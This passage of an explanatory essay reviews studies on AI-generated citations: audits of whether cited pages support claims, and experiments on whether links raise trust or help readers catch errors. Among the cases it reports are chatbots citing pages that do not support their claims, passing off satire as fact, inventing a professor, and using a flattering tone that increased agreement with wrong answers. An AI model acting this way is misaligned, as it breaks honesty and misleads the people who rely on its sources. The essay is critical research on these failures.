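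*Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which compared 14 models, found that when models searched more deeply, their cited pages supported fewer of their claims, although surface measures of the citations stayed about the same. The researchers interpret this as information overload, in which a model with too many documents can no longer match information to its source. A user who checked only that the links opened and looked relevant would probably not notice the decline.

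Newer systems are probably better, at least for everyday questions. The BBC offers the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison, because it ran two rounds of research on answers to its own questions. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind, sourcing or otherwise, fell from 51% in the round published in February 2025 to 37% in the second. Comparisons between different audits are less reliable. Liu and colleagues counted whole sentences, while the 2026 audit of AI Overviews counted claims, and a long sentence can fail in more ways than a short claim. Counting partial support as a failure, the share of citations that fell short still ranged from 6% for Claude on DRBench to 63% in OpenBioRQ, and someone reading a single answer can't tell where in that range it falls.

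### From the document to the passage

A sound citation helps only if the reader can find the evidence behind it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, looked at how nine AI systems display their sources. In July 2025 they asked each system the same 30 questions and collected 1,517 references. All nine placed references within the text. Six also showed them in a sidebar, and five also listed them at the end of the answer. Eight gave clickable URLs, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference.

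Claude gave exactly ten references every time, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a fixed setting, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1. Ten references may therefore reflect a design decision rather than thorough research.

Ouyang and Narechania also scored each reference out of 20 for its currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. ChatGPT averaged 15.48 and Hunyuan-TurboS, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, averaged 11.65. These scores are rough, since one researcher assigned them and the other reviewed them. Qwen's sources came second for authority but last for both relevance and accuracy, which suggests that a respectable publisher does not ensure that a page fits the question. The researchers also watched 12 students use the systems. With each system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references.

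A correct link to a forty-page guideline can still be useless to a doctor who has two minutes and needs one paragraph. Yet in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of papers cite whole documents, while 40% cite paragraphs and only 12% cite single sentences.

Small models, at least, also have difficulty pointing to the exact passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) developed FullCite, a method that requires a model to follow each claim with the name of a document and a word-for-word quotation from it. They tested it on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared the results with documents and passages already identified as the right evidence. Their main score, F1, combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

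On biomedical questions, Qwen, given only instructions, scored 58 for choosing the right documents and 6 for choosing the right passages. Gemma scored 37 and 29. Inexact quotation was part of the problem. When software replaced each nearly correct quotation with the closest real passage, Qwen's passage score rose from 6 to 24 on the biomedical questions and from 13 to 62 on questions about Wikipedia articles. The passage score may also somewhat understate performance, because a model can quote a passage that supports the claim and still lose points if the reference answer contains a different one.

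When Yeginbergen and colleagues gave the models five biomedical documents, 81.8% of the citations went to the first two, so the order of the search results partly determined what the models cited. The models cited least on yes-or-no questions, which they tended to answer without pointing to any document. A person who asks whether two drugs are safe together would probably want a source more than most people. Larger models may do better in these respects, but the researchers did not test any.

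### When every citation is correct

Even if every sentence had a citation that led to the exact passage supporting it, a model that accurately repeated a source's mistake would still get full marks for precision and recall. A model can also misidentify the kind of source it is using. In the EBU and BBC study, Perplexity told Radio France that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility and even shame. The claim came from a satirical column, but the answer didn't indicate that it was a joke.

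A source may also support a claim but not apply to the reader's problem. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and what she intends to do. The third depends partly on which patients a study included and how old the study is. A trial in adults can fully support the sentence "the drug lowered blood pressure in adults" and still be a poor basis for treating a child.

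Omissions are even harder to detect, because precision and recall are calculated from what the answer contains, and missing information has no citation to mark as wrong. When RTBF, a Belgian broadcaster, asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The journalist who reviewed the answer objected that these pages leave out the constitutional changes that allowed him to stay in office. *Does the Citation Matter?* mentions an earlier audit of AI Overviews on pregnancy and baby care, the vast majority of which lacked basic medical safeguards.

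*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on deep research tools, calls for links that show how each source bears on a claim and reveal contradictions. This would help with conflicts among the documents the system retrieved, but not with conflicts involving documents it never found. If ten trials have tested a drug, nine found no benefit, and the search returned only the tenth, the answer could still report that trial accurately and quote the right paragraph. A doctor who checked the answer against its source would find no mistake, and she would have to run her own search to learn about the other nine trials.

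## Do sources make people trust more, and do people open them?

Sources may change how much people trust an answer even if nobody opens them. Two randomised experiments measured this effect in spring 2024, when many people had never used an AI tool that cites sources. Citations raised trust a little in both experiments. The evidence on whether the quality of the citations matters is less clear than the papers' abstracts suggest.

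### Zero, one or five citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) paid 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any topic, and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers. Some participants saw them without citations, and others saw them with one or five. The citations came from a Google search for pages that matched the finished answer, so the model had not used any of them to write it. Some participants instead saw random links that the software had found for other people's questions.

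Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for one citation and 8.17 for five. The difference between no citations and one is about a sixth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues' analysis does not establish that random citations increase trust, although they write in the abstract that the increase "held true even when the citations were random". In a statistical model that allowed for age, education and politics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points, but they did not test whether that differs from zero. They directly compared random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations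 participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, slightly lower than for answers without citations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

"Checking" here means moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the address of the page. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. Until they did, a random citation looked the same as a valid one, so the gap of 0.27 points is puzzling. If irrelevant addresses in about a tenth of cases caused the whole gap, ratings in those cases must have fallen by nearly three points, and an average of 7.55 is far too high for that. Part of the gap is probably chance. The abstract may then be right after all, since a citation nobody checks should have the same effect whatever page it points to.

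Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. People were more likely to check an answer they trusted less, though the data can't show whether low trust led them to check or resulted from checking. Those who found an irrelevant address don't seem to have judged the chatbot more harshly afterwards, because their ratings of the next few answers did not change significantly.

The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was a mistake. If ChatGPT got most of these everyday questions right, slightly higher trust may have been more accurate.

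### The same text with and without links

In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, and their text was identical in every group. One group of 814 people saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw them with clickable links. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

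Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the main analysis overstates their certainty because it too counts several ratings from one person as independent. In a stricter check, Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments 500 times to see what chance alone would produce. A trust effect this large appeared in about 3% of the reshuffles. Colouring the statements that other web pages supported or contradicted lowered trust by 0.16 points.

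In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with one that was broken or led to an irrelevant page, and left the other links intact. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which they could not distinguish from no change. They conclude that links raise trust even when invented or broken, but the result shows only that people overlook a single bad link among good ones. An answer with only bad links might be trusted less, at least by people who click.

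Links also made participants spend 5.9 seconds longer on the page and make 0.33 more clicks per answer. The count includes every click on the page, even those on the rating scales. If all the extra clicks went to links, participants opened about one link for every three answers. The difference in clicks was largest at the beginning and shrank over the nine queries. Even at the beginning, the extra effort did not seem to help. Participants spent longest on their first answer, but those whose first answer contained a bad link trusted it no less than the others trusted theirs.

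The effect of links on trust was larger among people without a college degree than among graduates, larger among Democrats than among Republicans, and larger among people who had not worked in technology than among those who had. It was statistically significant for inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not for gun control, immigration, taxes, health care, vaccines or climate change. With an average effect this small, some topics would miss significance by chance, so these results are a poor guide to the topics where links affect trust.

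Every group read the same text, so the experiment measures trust but cannot show whether links make people accept errors. Testing that would require a true and a false version of each answer. Two of the answers happened to contain mistakes. The one about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links raised trust in this answer too, although the title alone should have made readers suspicious.

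### When the answer is political

People may care less about citations when they already have an opinion. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), a study presented to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, tested this with screenshots of chatbot answers to divisive questions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter. The researchers instructed the chatbots to answer as a liberal, moderate or conservative and to give either three citations or none. The main analysis covers 66 people who called themselves liberal or conservative.

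Citations had no significant effect on trust. On a seven-point scale, readers rated their trust in the chatbot's performance 0.55 points higher when its answers matched their politics than when its answers contradicted their politics, and their trust in its morality 0.97 points higher. Moderate answers scored about as high as matching ones.

With 66 people, the study could not have detected an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found, so the two results do not conflict. Whether participants agreed with the chatbot mattered much more than whether it cited sources. Perhaps a reader who rejects a chatbot's view of gun control also rejects the sources it chose. Participants saw only screenshots, so they could not open the sources to check them.

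### How often people click

Paid participants know researchers are studying them, so their behaviour may not be typical. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used Pew Research Center data on what 900 US adults did in their own browsers in March 2025. They had agreed to install tracking software, which recorded 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

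On search pages with a summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links, and they collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. On a phone, the sources may not appear until the user taps "Show more". Even at several times that rate, users would leave nearly all the cited pages unopened.

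Google also shows summaries more often for longer searches and questions, some of which may need no further reading. The differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but browsing data alone cannot prove that the summaries caused them. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) provides better evidence. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes it as covering 1,000 users over two weeks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, and that users were no more satisfied.

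People who need sources for their work click more, though still not often. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses logs from Asta, an AI tool for scientific research. Users clicked links in at least 15% of the reports that listed papers. For reports that answered a research question, the average click rate was 5.5% when an AI judge rated the report high quality and 3.8% when it rated the report low quality.

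Weak reports attracted fewer clicks, although they should have attracted more if people clicked to catch errors. The study treats clicks as a sign of success, partly because users who click on links are more likely to return, whereas Ding and colleagues interpret a check as a sign of distrust. Both interpretations can be right, because some people open a paper to test a claim and others open it because the answer made them want to read it. A click rate alone is therefore weak evidence that people are verifying claims, and satisfaction is even weaker evidence. In the small study by Ouyang and Narechania, students gave most of the systems high satisfaction scores although they clicked on few of the references. The highest click rate for any system was about 12%, for ChatGPT.

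### Checking somewhere else

People can also check an answer without opening its links. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy and could use any website or AI tool. A button on the page opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited. The questions were difficult because published sources conflict or are easy to misread. For example, some sources rank Venezuela above Colombia for number of plant species, although the most recent figures put Colombia ahead.

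In this experiment, 82 people visited at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 visited none. Only about 1% of the ordinary pages people visited came from links the chatbot supplied. Those who checked nearly always ran their own search, which the button made easy. Pew's 1% may therefore leave out people who doubted a summary and searched again. A new search can also turn up evidence the chatbot left out.

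The checking was not well aimed. Participants were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and differences between the questions explained almost none of the variation. What mattered was who the person was. People with more trust in chatbots visited fewer websites and asked the chatbot more follow-up questions, which amounts to asking the same witness twice. (Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end, so some people may have trusted less because they had found errors.)

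Visiting more websites also did not predict more right answers. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore come from the kind of people they are rather than from comparing tools.

Trust had no overall effect on accuracy because more trusting people were more often right in the half of cases where the chatbot was right and more often wrong in the half where it was wrong. In the earlier formula, they had a higher k and a lower c. If the chatbot had been wrong only a tenth of the time, they would probably have been more accurate overall than less trusting people.

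Tone also mattered. Half the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. They agreed with wrong answers more often than participants who used a neutral chatbot, and only seven people mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large, so a warm tone probably makes people agree in general. Tone may also affect how often people use source pages. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, found signs of this when 57 people searched for health information with one of two chatbots that differed in warmth and formality.

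The share of people who always check is surely lower in ordinary life than in this study. Most people will not install an extension that tracks them, and many left the study when asked to. Those who stayed faced six hard questions in a row, with a search button on each page.

### What people say they do

People say they click on links far more than browsing data show. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people, commissioned by the AOP, which represents UK publishers. In the survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-like search.

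The 34% is more than thirty times Pew's 1%. Some of that gap is due to differences in the countries, dates and questions, since asking "would you click on at least one of these?" encourages people to say yes. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain fully. People asked about a particular answer probably imagine caring about it, whereas most searches are for things they will soon forget.

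The publishers have a commercial interest in these findings. They lose visitors when readers stop at the summary, and they want AI companies to pay for their articles. In their articles about the survey, they use it to argue that AI companies depend on publishers. This is a reason to be cautious about the interpretation. However, high figures for intended clicking hardly help the publishers' case, and the pattern of readers stopping at the summary matches Pew's data.

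In the survey, trust in the answer also rose with trust in the cited publisher. According to Press Gazette, more than 90% of people who completely trusted the source also trusted the answer, compared with about 25% of those who felt neutral and 10% of those who completely distrusted it. About a third of those who completely trusted the source said they would stop at the answer without opening the source, as did about a third of those who completely distrusted it. Those who trusted the source may be trusting a claim that the newspaper never published. In addition, 37% of respondents did not know that AI tools can fabricate information or sources.

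People's accounts of when they check may be no more reliable. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Yet 145 had visited ordinary websites either for all six questions or for none. Some may have found all six answers suspicious, but it is at least as likely that many people follow a habit and later describe it as a series of judgements.

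### Why trust a page nobody has opened?

One explanation is social proof, the tendency to take other people's behaviour or approval as evidence. A citation suggests that somebody outside the system supports the statement. This explanation fits the publishers' survey, where trust in an answer followed trust in the cited brand. It fits Ding and colleagues' results less well, because five supporters should be more convincing than one. Ding and colleagues suggest that each extra citation adds less trust. Another possibility is that people were responding to the format, and one number in brackets is enough to make a text look researched.

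Ding and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a car with a trusted mechanic and goes home. On this view, citations raise trust because they make monitoring possible, and that trust then makes people less likely to check them. Trust and checking were negatively related in both Ding's and Yazan's experiments, which fits this view. Li and Aral's results complicate it, since links raised both trust and clicks. But adding links can increase clicking even if most people feel reassured and don't open them, because people who see no links have nothing to click. In Li and Aral's data, more trusting participants also clicked slightly more and spent less time on the page, which looks more like quick acceptance than monitoring.

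The simplest explanation is that checking takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the loss it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time spent. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, a check corrects 70% of the errors, and it takes two minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if an error would do the reader harm equivalent to losing about 29 minutes. Most questions about films and recipes fall below that threshold, but a question about the dose of a medicine does not. A click rate of 1% may therefore be sensible for many Google searches.

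But readers do not know the error rate and have to guess it from what is on the screen. If a row of citations makes a reader believe that only 5% of answers are wrong, the threshold rises to 57 minutes and she will skip more checks. Skipping them is rational if cited answers really do contain fewer errors. The time a check takes also cannot explain everything. Moving a mouse over a citation number takes a second, yet participants in Ding's experiment did it for fewer than one in ten cited answers. They had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so even a second may have seemed wasted. Yazan's participants did have a small bonus at stake, but their all-or-nothing checking does not suggest that they weighed each question separately.

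### Does the risk of being caught keep citations honest?

Trusting a citation without opening it can be reasonable. Hardly anyone looks up the footnotes in a history book, and readers are not foolish to believe it. A historian who cites a page lets anyone check her claim, and she would lose her reputation if the page didn't support it. Because of that risk, a footnote is evidence that she has checked the source, and readers can rely on the few people who do look it up.

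This works for a book because many people read the same text. If 1,000 people read a page and each has a 1% chance of looking up a given footnote, someone almost certainly will. When a chatbot writes an answer for one person, there are no other readers to check its sources for her. If she has a 1% chance of opening the link, there is a 99% chance that nobody opens it.

The software also has no reputation to lose. It can attach a citation to a false sentence as easily as to a true one, and the reputation that readers see on the screen is usually that of the cited publisher, which did not choose to be cited. The company behind the software does have a reputation, which gives it an incentive to make citations better on average, provided that users notice, complain or leave. If its product gives a million people a wrong citation and 1% of them open it, 10,000 people have a chance to notice. The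 experiments give little sign that users would react, since Ding's participants did not lose trust after seeing an irrelevant address and Li and Aral's did not react to bad links.

So the defence cannot rest on exposure alone. A citation is evidence for a statement only if the system attaches citations to true statements more often than to false ones. In an invented example, 90% of a system's statements are true, and it cites a source for 95% of those.

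| Share of false statements that get a citation | Chance that a cited statement is true |
|---|---|
| 95% | 90% |
| 60% | 93% |
| 10% | 99% |

In the first row, readers who don't open the citation learn nothing from it, because false statements are cited as often as true ones. The system in the last row looks for supporting evidence and, when it finds none, omits the citation or the whole sentence. Its readers can reasonably trust cited statements more than uncited ones. A citation can be informative even if it takes no effort to produce, as long as the system withholds citations from statements that fail a test.

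A reader cannot tell from one answer which row applies, but she could find out from an audit of the tool on questions like hers, or by checking enough of its citations herself. If a hospital regularly checks a sample of its diagnostic tool's citations and publishes the results, a doctor there can reasonably leave most links closed. She would still have reason to open one before prescribing a dangerous drug, because a mistake could do so much harm that even a 1% error rate justifies two minutes of reading.

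## Do sources help people reject wrong answers?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 US adults right and wrong AI answers, some with sources and some without, and recorded what they decided. Sources helped participants reject wrong answers, but even in the best condition they accepted more than two thirds of them.

### An AI that was wrong half the time

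Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. (About 48% do.) With each question they saw a reply from "Theta", which the researchers introduced as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The researchers had prepared the replies beforehand, using ChatGPT and Perplexity, so that Theta was right exactly half the time. They did not tell participants this or give them feedback on their answers.

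Each reply gave a one-sentence answer, either alone or with an explanation, three links, or both. Every participant saw each of the four versions once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so people who read them had a fair chance of noticing a wrong answer.

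The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

The top row is k in the earlier formula (right advice kept), and the bottom row is c (wrong advice corrected). As with the used cars, rejecting a wrong answer meant giving the right one.

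Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful. When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Overall agreement hardly changed, so sources did not simply make participants more or less trusting. The rise for right answers may be due to chance, since Kim and colleagues do not report it as significant. There is stronger evidence that sources affect agreement with right and wrong answers differently.

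Sources helped less when the answer also came with an explanation, as most chatbots' answers do. Adding sources to an explained answer raised the share of errors that people caught from 17.2% to 23.1%. People caught about the same share, 21.8%, when the answer had no sources or explanation, so the sources did little more than offset the harm from the explanation.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes", then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, so Brazil's share is about half. Participants answered correctly in 30.3% of cases with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of cases with a consistent one. Nobody saw a consistent explanation for the same three wrong answers, so the difference may only mean that those questions were easier. Participants still agreed with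 the wrong answer in about 70% of cases where its own explanation contradicted it.

### Most participants never clicked

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, 74 opened links for some of the four sourced answers they saw, and 45 opened at least one link for all four. Participants clicked on 26% of the sourced answers, and no more often when Theta was wrong than when it was right. People probably check more when somebody is watching. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT on a video call while thinking aloud, and their click rate was 64%.

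Participants were more often right when they had opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, they gave the right answer in 37.0% of cases where they had opened a link and 24.2% of cases where they had not. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. This comparison isn't randomised, so part of the difference may come from the kind of people who click. But when answers came with sources and no explanation, participants also spent about 30 seconds longer on wrong answers and only 11 seconds longer on right ones. Some were apparently trying to resolve a conflict between the answer and the page, and 45 wrote afterwards that they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted it.

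Even people who didn't open the links seem to have benefited. They rejected 24.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. If clickers and non-clickers would have done equally well without links, clicking explains only a little over half of the total improvement. The rest may be due to chance or to hints from the visible web addresses.

A success rate of 37% after opening an accurate source is also rather low. One reason may be how the researchers found the links. They gave Perplexity the same prompts they had given ChatGPT, and for wrong answers they had asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. A search that starts from a false claim may return accurate pages that don't directly address the mistake. Participants also had to search a whole web page for the relevant figure, and they received a flat $3.75 whether or not they found it.

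Checking sources sometimes helped people reject a wrong answer. In the think-aloud study, one question was about putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant first accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it.

### When would it be better to accept everything?

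Kim and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 50% so that they could compare right and wrong answers evenly, and they note that the best systems could do far better. The table uses the earlier formula to give the share of final answers that would be right with a more accurate AI, if participants still accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates.

| How often the AI is right | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both | Accept everything |
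|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 53.6% | 59.9% | 60.9% | 62.9% | 70% |
| 90% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 90% |

Showing sources without an explanation is best when the AI is often wrong, because people then catch more errors. But they also reject more right answers, and this matters more as the AI improves. If p is the chance that the AI is right, sources alone beat sources with an explanation only if

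(1 − p)(0.318 − 0.231) > p(0.799 − 0.734)

which means that the AI must be right less than about 57% of the time. This threshold is very rough, because either difference could easily be several points larger or smaller. If explanations raised the acceptance of right answers by 3 points instead of 6.5, for instance, it would be 74%.

The comparison with accepting everything is worse for the participants. With both sources and an explanation, they would beat blind acceptance only if

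(1 − p) × 0.231 > p × 0.201

or when the AI is right less than about 53% of the time. Better error detection alone would not solve this problem. People who reject a fifth of right answers, as these participants did, would fall behind blind acceptance once the AI was right more than 83% of the time, even if they caught every single error.

This doesn't mean people should accept whatever a good AI tells them, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that mislead people. They tested 32 questions on 50 people, who answered without help, and kept twelve that fewer than half got right. Guessing would have produced about half, so people's intuitions on these questions tended to be wrong. In the first table, participants given a bare answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (78.2% of the time) than when it was right (67.2%), presumably because these questions made the wrong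 answers sound more plausible.

On such questions, like whether lungs or skin contain more water, a person's own judgement makes both k and c worse. On questions she knows something about, like a doctor's questions about a disease she has treated for twenty years, her knowledge would help her keep right answers and notice wrong ones, and the thresholds would be higher. Experience with an AI would also change the rates. People who had used one for months and found it right nine times out of ten would probably accept more of its answers, including more of the wrong ones.

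### When people do read the evidence

Most of Kim's participants never opened a source, so the results mainly reflect the effect of having links available, rather than of reading them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the effect of reading sources. They asked 162 people to judge details, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third an explanation written by an AI that had read the article. The researchers left out data from people who mostly didn't open this material, and recruited replacements for those who repeatedly ignored it.

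Irons and colleagues report how often each group was right and how often it accepted the AI's answer. These two rates determine k and c. With 30% of the AI's answers wrong, accuracy is 0.7k + 0.3c and acceptance is 0.7k + 0.3(1 − c), so accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.6c − 0.3. The middle columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Material | Overall accuracy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers caught | Time per correct judgement |
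|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 41% | 25 seconds |

All three groups did better than the 70% they would have got by accepting everything. The two groups with original text caught about twice as many errors as the participants in Kim's study who clicked. Their task was easier, because the evidence was in one article or three paragraphs and some errors were glaring, such as an answer that put a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Still, the results show that ordinary people can catch most errors if the evidence is nearby and they look at it.

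As in Kim's experiment, an explanation led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Participants given AI explanations caught the fewest errors and trusted the AI's answers most, with an average trust rating of 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those given the full article and 4.3 for those given the paragraphs.

With a more accurate AI, the people who saw the AI explanation might have been the most accurate group. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and each group had still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, final accuracy would have been about 92% with the AI explanation, 89% with the full article and 84% with the paragraphs. People who saw only paragraphs may have rejected some right answers because the paragraphs lacked the relevant detail. This seems most likely for longer answers, such as lists and summaries, which they accepted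 less often than people with the full article did. The observed differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so the order of the groups is uncertain even for the AI they actually used.

### Search results beside the answer

Readers see the evidence behind a link only if they click it. In an experiment with 560 people, reported in *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) displayed some of the evidence directly. Participants rated nine AI answers to everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Three answers were accurate, three contained a small error, such as the claim that swallowed gum can often block the intestines, and three were plainly absurd.

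A control group saw only the answers. Another group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of it, which made the check hard to skip. The table shows how accurate each group rated the answers, from 1 to 5.

| | Accurate answers | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
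| With search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| With own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers without lowering those of accurate ones. The gap in ratings between accurate answers and those with small errors roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 with ready-made results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Even after searching, participants on average rated answers with small errors above the middle of the scale. The experiment recorded only ratings, so it is unclear how many people would have acted on these answers.

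Running their own search also made people rate accurate answers higher, but ready-made results did not. Nahar and colleagues checked whether people who ran their own search had found better pages, but about nine in ten searches of either kind turned up at least one correct answer. They suggest that people are suspicious when an AI supplies the evidence confirming its own answer. That is possible, but people who searched for themselves may also have paid closer attention to what they found.

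It probably helped that the researchers searched for the question, whereas some citation software searches for pages that match a finished answer. A search for what happens when you swallow gum brings up pages that say it usually passes through. A search for gum blocking the intestines brings up the rare cases in which it did, which can make the false answer look well supported.

Search results also lowered participants' opinion of the AI model, from 3.55 to about 3.3 out of 5. This gives the company that makes the model a reason not to show them, even though they helped users notice errors. But two thirds of the answers were false, so a lower opinion was deserved. Search results might have improved the reputation of a model that was nearly always right.

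### General doubt is not enough

If search results make people think less of an AI, simply warning them that AI is unreliable might give the same protection. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,223 people, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They use "source" to mean the AI that wrote a text, not the documents it cites. Participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everybody. They then rated how far they agreed with statements on the subject.

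Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and invent facts. In both experiments, the passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information, had no detectable effect on either.

In the second experiment, some participants instead read a short correction after the article. They read that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, along with a summary of the main criticisms of the theory. The correction did reduce the article's influence. When people got both the warning and the correction, their views did not differ measurably from those of people who had never read the article.

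The contrast between the warning and the correction is weaker than it looks. In the second experiment, the warning also reduced the article's influence a little, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. With more participants, the warning might have been found to help somewhat. Agreement with a statement about tax cuts is also an imperfect measure of error, because people can support tax cuts for reasons unrelated to the article.

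Still, a general warning is probably not enough, because knowing that chatbots invent experts doesn't tell a reader whether a particular expert is real. The article in the second experiment cited research by a Professor Michael Roberts, whom ChatGPT had made up. To discover this, a reader would need to look him up, or follow a link and find that the study doesn't exist. Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings have weak and mixed effects, and that cues that make checking easier, such as citations, work more reliably.

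### Can links raise trust and still expose errors?

In Kim's study, sources led more people to reject Theta's wrong answers but also made people more confident in their final answers. When Theta was wrong, average confidence rose from 4.92 on a seven-point scale with a bare answer to 5.43 with sources and 5.61 with sources and an explanation. Participants also thought that Theta had justified its wrong answers better. These results therefore do not conflict with the experiments in which links raised trust even though few people opened them.

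A link can raise average trust in a wrong answer even when fewer people follow it, because the average combines people who behave differently. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer with a link. 75 of them leave the link closed and feel slightly reassured, while 25 open it and ten of those discover the mistake. Average trust may then rise, although those ten no longer follow the answer. The ten can also become more confident, since they now have good grounds for their own answer. A higher trust rating therefore doesn't prove that links mislead people.

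The experiments also differed in what they varied. Kim and colleagues used good links and varied whether the answer was true, while Li and Aral, like Ding and colleagues, varied the links. Kim's experiment therefore shows that good links can expose wrong answers, but not what happens when the links are bad.

This is a serious gap, because a wrong answer and a bad link often have the same cause. If the AI misread a good page, anyone who opens the link can find the mistake, as in Kim's experiment. If the page has nothing to do with the answer, a careful reader may become suspicious but won't learn the right answer. If the page itself is wrong, checking it will make the reader more confident in the error. The benefit Kim and colleagues measured probably applies mainly when the AI has misread a good page.

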